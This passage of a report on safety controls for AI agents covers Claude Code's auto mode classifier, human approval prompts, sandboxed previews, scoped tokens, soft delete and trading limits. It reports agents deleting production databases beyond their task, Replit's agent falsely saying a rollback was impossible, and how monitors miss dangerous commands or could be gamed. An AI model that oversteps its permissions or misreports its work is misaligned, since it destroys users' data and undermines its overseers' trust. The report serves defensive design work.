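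Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent would also block actions that users had clearly requested in slightly different words.

Grigorev's deletion would probably have been difficult for the classifier to judge, because he had asked the agent to delete duplicates. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get a command approved. But without the output, the classifier could not have detected that the state file listed the live course platform.

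Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate* by giving Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions it should have blocked, a result also reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* This was partly because the classifier does not examine edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions studied. Most everyday requests are clearer than these, so 81 percent is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use. But the classifier is weakest on vague requests, which most often lead agents to delete the wrong thing.

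### Whether auto mode reduces harm in practice

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

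Users in this comparison chose the mode themselves rather than being assigned one at random. Someone who switches to manual approval for dangerous work will have more accidents in that mode even if it is safer. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions were flagged, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

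Some users choose their mode this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, collects accounts from satisfied customers. In it, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Engineers at two other companies keep control of messages and code reviews that go to other people.

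Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. This advice makes sense if reviews are rare and deliberate, even though people in one study caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. An engineer who checks ten production commands in a week is more likely to read them than one who clicks through a hundred prompts in a day.

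### Commands that do not show their effects

Attention alone may not be enough, because the text of a command can leave out important information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so in some projects it can remove the source code and its history. A person or model that sees only the command cannot tell what it will delete.

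The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9 percent of the dangerous tasks. The researchers ran it with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the results may not apply to Anthropic's own version.

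Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container with no network access. It then gives a second model a short report of what changed and undoes the changes if that model rejects them. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3 percent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0 percent of the safe twins. When the second model relied on predicted effects instead of observed ones, it prevented at least as much harm but blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins.

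In one task, a database migration also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the second model blocked the command. A similar report could have exposed the "prisma migrate diff" command that emptied a developer's website database, provided the trial ran on a copy.

The same approach is much less useful for actions on another company's systems, because nobody can test a payment or an email by sending it and then taking it back. If PocketOS had used Caper, the isolated container would have blocked the request to Railway. The report would have shown an attempted connection but not a deleted volume, so the approver would still have had to know what "volumeDelete" did.

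### Sending people fewer prompts

A person who reviews fewer actions may catch more of the dangerous ones, even though some never reach them. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, one of them dangerous. If the user has to approve all 500, the chance of blocking the dangerous one is about 5 percent for most of the session, going by Anthropic's study. Now suppose a program sends the user only the 20 riskiest actions, and there is a 90 percent chance that the dangerous one is among them. A user who is still fresh catches about 17 percent of the dangerous commands they see:

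0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0.15

The chance of blocking the action triples to about 15 percent. The program only has to pick out the dangerous action 29 percent of the time to break even. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a mathematical model of a reviewer who gets tired, but does not test it on people.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also limits what needs review. Wu and colleagues note that by default its automatic reviewer checks only requests that reach outside the agent's workspace. This works best when the workspace holds nothing irreplaceable, since actions inside it go ahead without this review.

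Still, blocking 15 percent is poor protection, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough alone. In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven. A second group was asked about only ten actions, chosen by a model and including all seven, and blocked 53.9 percent. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

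A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. This group blocked the least. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people approved 133 when prompted. Even so, participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

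### Prompts that state the consequence

Yan's participants blocked a much larger share of actions than the testers in Anthropic's study. The actions in Yan's study were different and often less serious, and the prompts described them in plain language, including any money, data or recipient involved. Even so, more than a third of the participants in the first two groups approved permanently deleting a work timesheet, which nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

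*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of the prompt matters. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The file name and recipient look fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the agent did earlier.

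The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
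| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Also stating the consequence may not have helped, since the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People will also check more carefully when they expect half of all requests to be unsafe than when they see one dangerous command in a thousand.

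Reading 100 good prompts at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes, so a company that wants informed approvals also has to reduce the number of prompts. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed, which would help people decide which prompts to spend time on.

The description of an action's consequences must also come from a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues take theirs from a record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. If the agent at PocketOS had written the approval prompt from its guess about staging, Crane might have read "delete unused staging volume" and agreed. Railway could have supplied an accurate warning because it knew what was on the volume.

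### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Some agents ask people to approve a plan before they start work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, gives the coding agent Devin as an example. It finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while prompts for single commands, often one line of code, give them the least.

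Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans and think about them. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions, because people also reject a plan when they want a different design or have changed their minds. Nobody seems to have repeated the 1,053-tester study with dangerous steps planted in plans.

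Plan review also cannot catch actions that the agent decides on after approval, however carefully the reviewer reads. At PocketOS, a plan for the original task would not have included the deletion, because the agent decided on it only partway through. Approving the plan would have protected the data only if the agent had needed new approval before doing anything outside it. A program would have to enforce that requirement, since agents do not always follow instructions.

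## Limits that software enforces before an action takes effect

A person or model that approves commands has to judge each one as it arrives. With a software limit, someone sets the rule beforehand, for example that no basket of orders may exceed $4 billion or that a certain access token may not delete anything. A program then applies the rule equally well to every request, however many arrive. But the program cannot recognise a sensible exception, or a harmful request that breaks no rule.

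| Limit | What the program checks | What happens if the check fails | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | The size of one order or request | The program rejects it | The limit is too high, or the user splits the request |
| Rate limit | The number of requests in a period | The program rejects or delays the extra ones | One request can do all the damage |
| Kill switch | Whether someone has activated it | The program cancels pending actions and refuses new ones | Someone has to notice trouble first |
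| Scoped credential | Whether the token permits this operation on this resource | The service refuses the request | A broader token is within reach |
| Separate staging copy | Whether the login belongs to the live system | The live system refuses the connection | The two systems share a login or address |
| Deletion protection | Whether the setting is on | The service refuses to delete | The same account can switch it off |
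| Soft delete | Whether the waiting period has passed | The data stay recoverable | Nobody notices in time |

### The trading controls that EU law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) makes several of these limits compulsory for firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 15 requires five controls on orders, which ESMA lists in its briefing:

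- A price collar rejects orders priced outside a set range.
- A maximum order value limits the amount of money in one order.
- A maximum order volume limits the number of shares or other units.
- A message limit caps how many messages a firm sends to an exchange.
- An execution throttle caps how often an algorithm can repeat the same strategy.

These limits must be hard blocks, and ESMA adds that traders must not be able to get around one by splitting a rejected order into smaller orders.

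Algorithms routinely split orders into pieces, which creates a similar gap. If a trader means to sell $100,000 of shares but enters $10 million, the algorithm could divide the order into 1,000 child orders of $10,000, each of which passes a $1 million limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order too. Firms should also add up the child orders as the algorithm sends them, so that the total cannot exceed the parent order. Knight's router did not check this running total.

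Firms choose their own limits, though ESMA wants risk and compliance staff involved. A firm that leaves out one of the five controls has to justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. The controls apply to each financial instrument separately, so a firm could have all five and still have no limit on the total value of a basket, as at Citigroup's London desk.

Article 12 contains the kill switch requirement mentioned earlier. The switch must work on every trading venue the firm uses, but completed trades stand.

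A firm with a serious system fault may have trouble cancelling its own orders. A companion regulation, 2017/584, therefore gives exchanges their own kill switch, which they can use at a member's request. Under the text reproduced by Better Regulation, exchanges must also limit how many orders each member sends per second.

The rules have changed little since. The February 2026 briefing is non-binding, according to ESMA (2026), and complements the existing requirements. Its most useful addition may be its recommendation that traders should have to do something active to dismiss a soft warning, such as re-entering the order's details.

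### What a token permits

Hosting companies also limit how often customers can send requests, mainly to protect their systems from overload. Railway's *Public API* lists limits of 50 requests a second and 10,000 an hour for customers on its Pro plan. If a deletion counts as one request, an agent could delete 50 volumes in a second without exceeding either limit.

A scoped credential is better suited to this problem because it limits the kinds of request its holder can make. The service checks each request against the credential's permissions and refuses any they don't allow. This works even if an agent finds the credential in an unrelated file, since the permissions stay the same whoever uses it.

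Customers still cannot create read-only tokens in Railway's dashboard. In August 2026 a customer, dimau, asked for one in the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, so that an agent could not delete production data. Another forum member replied that Railway had none, and suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS had given its agent written rules of that kind.

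Railway has since added access groups, which control the projects people can reach through its API and agent tools. But if someone has two roles in the same project, Railway applies the higher one, so a role meant to limit their access can have no effect.

Akamai, another hosting company, does restrict tokens by type of resource. Its *Delete a volume* specifies that a token needs the permission "volumes:read_write", which a token created only to manage web addresses, like the one at PocketOS, would not have. But Akamai also warns that nobody can undo the deletion, so a customer who gives an agent the wrong token has no waiting period in which to recover the volume.

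### Two harmless deletions that nothing would have stopped

A company can have the same gap for months without losing any data. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off their coding agents' approval prompts because the prompts slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials that gave access to the production databases.

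While debugging, two of the agents sent production systems "DROP TABLE" commands, which delete a table and everything in it. Each table was a temporary one that the developer had just created and planned to rebuild. The company's review found that both deletions were authorised and that no production data was lost, so the company did not treat either as a security incident.

But no control distinguished a temporary table from a critical one. If an agent had named the customers' table by mistake, the command would still have run. The two deletions were harmless because both agents happened to choose the right target.

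Salomon and colleagues argue that a company should treat this arrangement as the vulnerability and keep it on record until someone changes the permissions. An alert about one command is too narrow, because the next task may produce a different one. They recommend read-only access to production by default, temporary write access when a task needs it, and separate authorisation before anyone changes the structure of a live database. The company should then test every affected computer to confirm that the database rejects the command.

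The authors work for a company that sells security products for coding agents, and they have not released the records behind the story. They acknowledge that one anonymous case cannot show how common the problem is. Their argument doesn't depend on how common it is, and anyone with the same settings can check whether a database would refuse such a command.

Read-only access would also have blocked the two legitimate deletions. Giving each agent its own database account is less disruptive. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, an ordinary account can delete a table only if it owns the table or the group of tables that contains it. An agent could then create and delete temporary tables, but the database would reject any attempt to delete the customers' table.

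### Replit's separate databases

Replit separated development from production more thoroughly after its agent deleted Lemkin's data. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to production databases while Lemkin was still building the application. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that Replit introduced separate development and production databases within days, at first as a test version for new applications.

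According to Replit, the agent can no longer modify the production database. It can read live data only through a replica, a continuously updated copy that does not accept changes.

Other changes dealt with the agent's false statement that a rollback was impossible. On 1 August 2025, Replit gave the agent access to the company's documentation so it could look up how a rollback works (Replit, 2025). That makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Recovery now depends less on the agent's advice because Replit keeps seven days of history for each production database by default, and a user can restore the data to any second within that period.

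Structural changes to the database must still reach production, so when a user publishes a new version, Replit applies those made during development, such as new or deleted columns. It first flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and waits for the user's approval. If the user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the old column along with its data. A careless click can therefore still destroy live data, although the user gets a specific warning when they expect to make changes.

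The separation also depends on where an application keeps its data. Some applications use an external database from another company, and the user has saved that database's address and password in the project. Replit's restriction on its own production databases would not protect the external database.

Copying an application on Replit used to copy its database address too, so the original and the copy shared one database. Someone experimenting with the copy could have changed the original's live data. Replit shut down the shared databases on 8 June 2026.

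### Deletion protection

Deletion protection, the setting that would have saved Grigorev's database, blocks a delete request no matter who sends it or what their token permits. But an agent with permission to change settings could switch it off and try again. It might do so without bad intent, because it can learn from the error message which setting to change. The company can prevent this by allowing changes to the setting only from an account the agent cannot use.

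The setting also protects only the database as a whole, so it would not have stopped the "prisma migrate diff" command that emptied 22 tables but left the database in place. Individual tables need separate protection, such as restricted accounts or a continuous history like Replit's.

### What Railway changed after PocketOS

Railway released its main fix on 1 May 2026, a week after the deletion. *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the API would hold deleted volumes for 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab writes that the company also delayed the deletion of backups and planned to make each token's level of access clearer.

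Railway had already received a warning about this gap. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, a user reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had used the same API command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and had chosen the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee did not mention the disaster backups that Railway later used for PocketOS.

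The delay seems to have been useful soon after its release. On 5 May another customer accidentally deleted a production volume. According to an automatic reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), Railway had already emailed the customer a link for restoring it. The deletion could now be reversed, though it is unclear from the exchange whether the customer used the link.

The emailed link is also a weak point. A reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* says that a deleted volume is frozen and that the link is the way to restore it. A company whose administrators ignore automatic emails, as Knight's staff did, could let the 48 hours run out. In *Deleted data*, another customer, willykleitinho, forgot the date on which two volumes were due to disappear and asked about them a day too late.

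In an article on the design of Railway's delayed deletion, Abdelwahab describes a function that deletes a volume immediately if the delay setting is off or certain details, such as the user's identity, are missing. A safer function would always delay unless it received a specific, authorised request for immediate deletion. A programmer who forgot to supply a detail would then cause an unnecessary wait instead of a permanent loss.

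In August 2026, Railway filled another gap of this kind by adding a way to restore a storage bucket, which holds files, while its deletion is pending (Railway, 2026). Buckets already had a waiting period before deletion, but it was of little use to customers because they could not cancel the deletion from the dashboard.

### How long the wait should be

A longer delay saves more data but costs more storage. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

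A hosting company receives 10,000 requests a month to delete a volume, and 100 of them are mistakes. Customers notice 30 percent of the mistakes within an hour, 95 percent within 24 hours and 98 percent within 72 hours. They cancel as soon as they notice. The average volume holds 50 gigabytes, and storage costs $0.15 per gigabyte for a month of 720 hours. Keeping every deleted volume for d hours costs

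10,000 × 50 × $0.15 × d ÷ 720 ≈ $104 × d

| Delay | Mistakes undone | Volumes lost by mistake | Storage cost per month | Legitimate deletions delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 70 | $104 | 9,900, by 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 95 | 5 | $2,500 | 9,900, by 24 hours |
| 72 hours | 98 | 2 | $7,500 | 9,900, by 72 hours |

Extending the delay from one hour to 24 saves another 65 volumes for about $2,400, or $37 each. Extending it to 72 hours saves only three more for $5,000, or about $1,670 each. That is still worth paying if losing a volume costs a customer $20,000. But if the host pays for the storage and the customer bears the loss, the host may prefer the shorter delay.

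The averages also don't show how weekends can delay discovery. If someone deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed. A 72-hour delay would cover this case, but Railway's 48-hour delay would not. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, although Crane found out within minutes.

For most of the 9,900 legitimate deletions, the wait does little harm. It matters more for data that are dangerous to keep, such as a leaked list of passwords or medical records that a patient wants erased. An intruder who reached the hidden copy could still read it for up to 72 hours.

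The host can reduce this risk by immediately blocking all ordinary access and letting only a few recovery staff reach the copy. It could also offer immediate erasure with a second person's approval, but this option would need careful protection because an agent that could use it could bypass the delay.

Soft delete also complicates software when a company applies it to single records. In *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, Willison relays the programmer Brandur's argument that marking rows as deleted but leaving them in the table adds risk to every other query. A programmer who forgets to exclude the marked rows might bill a customer who has left. Brandur suggests moving deleted records to a separate table, which also makes them easier to remove once they have expired.

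### What limits cost, and why people loosen them

Every limit will sometimes get in the way of legitimate work. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, describes trying five times to delete an unneeded volume. Each time the software reported success, but the volume stayed on the list because Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. The storage cost only about $0.02 a month, but the customer lost time looking for a fault that did not exist. The customer pointed out that a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have prevented the confusion.

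A broker's limit can reject a large but correct order in a fast market, and better messages won't prevent that. The broker can reduce such cases by setting the limit well above normal business and having someone on duty who can review and raise it quickly. ESMA allows firms to revise hard blocks but wants risk and compliance staff to take part, so the trader whose order was rejected cannot change the limit alone.

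A firm that wants no interruptions at all may set a limit so high that it hardly restricts anything. To avoid this, the firm can start from the loss it could survive and work backwards. Suppose a broker can afford to lose $10 million and expects to lose 5 percent when it sells an unwanted position. Its limit should then be no higher than

$10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million

If normal business regularly needs more than $200 million, an ordinary day's positions are already large enough to ruin the broker, and it needs more capital or separate limits for each program. The broker would not have discovered this if it had copied the limit from last year's busiest day.

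Even a strict limit can't stop harmful requests that bypass it, as happened at Knight and Railway. Placing the limit at the last point that every request must pass fixes this. Railway had such a point, because its dashboard uses the same API that the company offers to customers.

People also switch off limits they find inconvenient. The developers in the account by Salomon and colleagues disabled approval prompts to work faster, and Replit's customers can shorten their database history to six hours, or turn it off, to save on storage. A company cannot prevent all of this, but it can require two people to disable a limit and have the limit turn back on automatically after a few hours, so that a temporary exception is less likely to become permanent.

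### Harms that stay within the limits

A limit on each action does not limit the total. An agent allowed to make payments of up to $1,000 can spend $360,000 by making 400 payments of $900. A daily cap of $20,000 would stop it after 22 of these payments, but an agent that made 20 a day would stay under the cap and spend $360,000 in 20 days. To catch this early, the company would need someone to review the payments at least once a week.

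A single payment can also be wrong without being too large. A program that checks only amounts will allow a $900 payment to a fraudster. Restricting payments to approved suppliers would prevent that, but not a payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. To catch that, someone has to compare the invoice with the delivery and judge the particular case.

Read-only access does not prevent disclosure, as the Medicare case showed. To prevent it, the company would need to restrict which records the agent can read and where it can send them.

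Small errors in permitted changes can go unnoticed until the recovery period has passed. Suppose an agent is allowed to update prices in an online shop and sets a few slightly too low each day. No single change looks unusual, so the shop notices the errors only when it closes its monthly accounts. If it keeps seven days of database history, it can no longer restore the prices from before the first error. Even a longer history would not recover the money, because customers have already bought goods at the lower prices.
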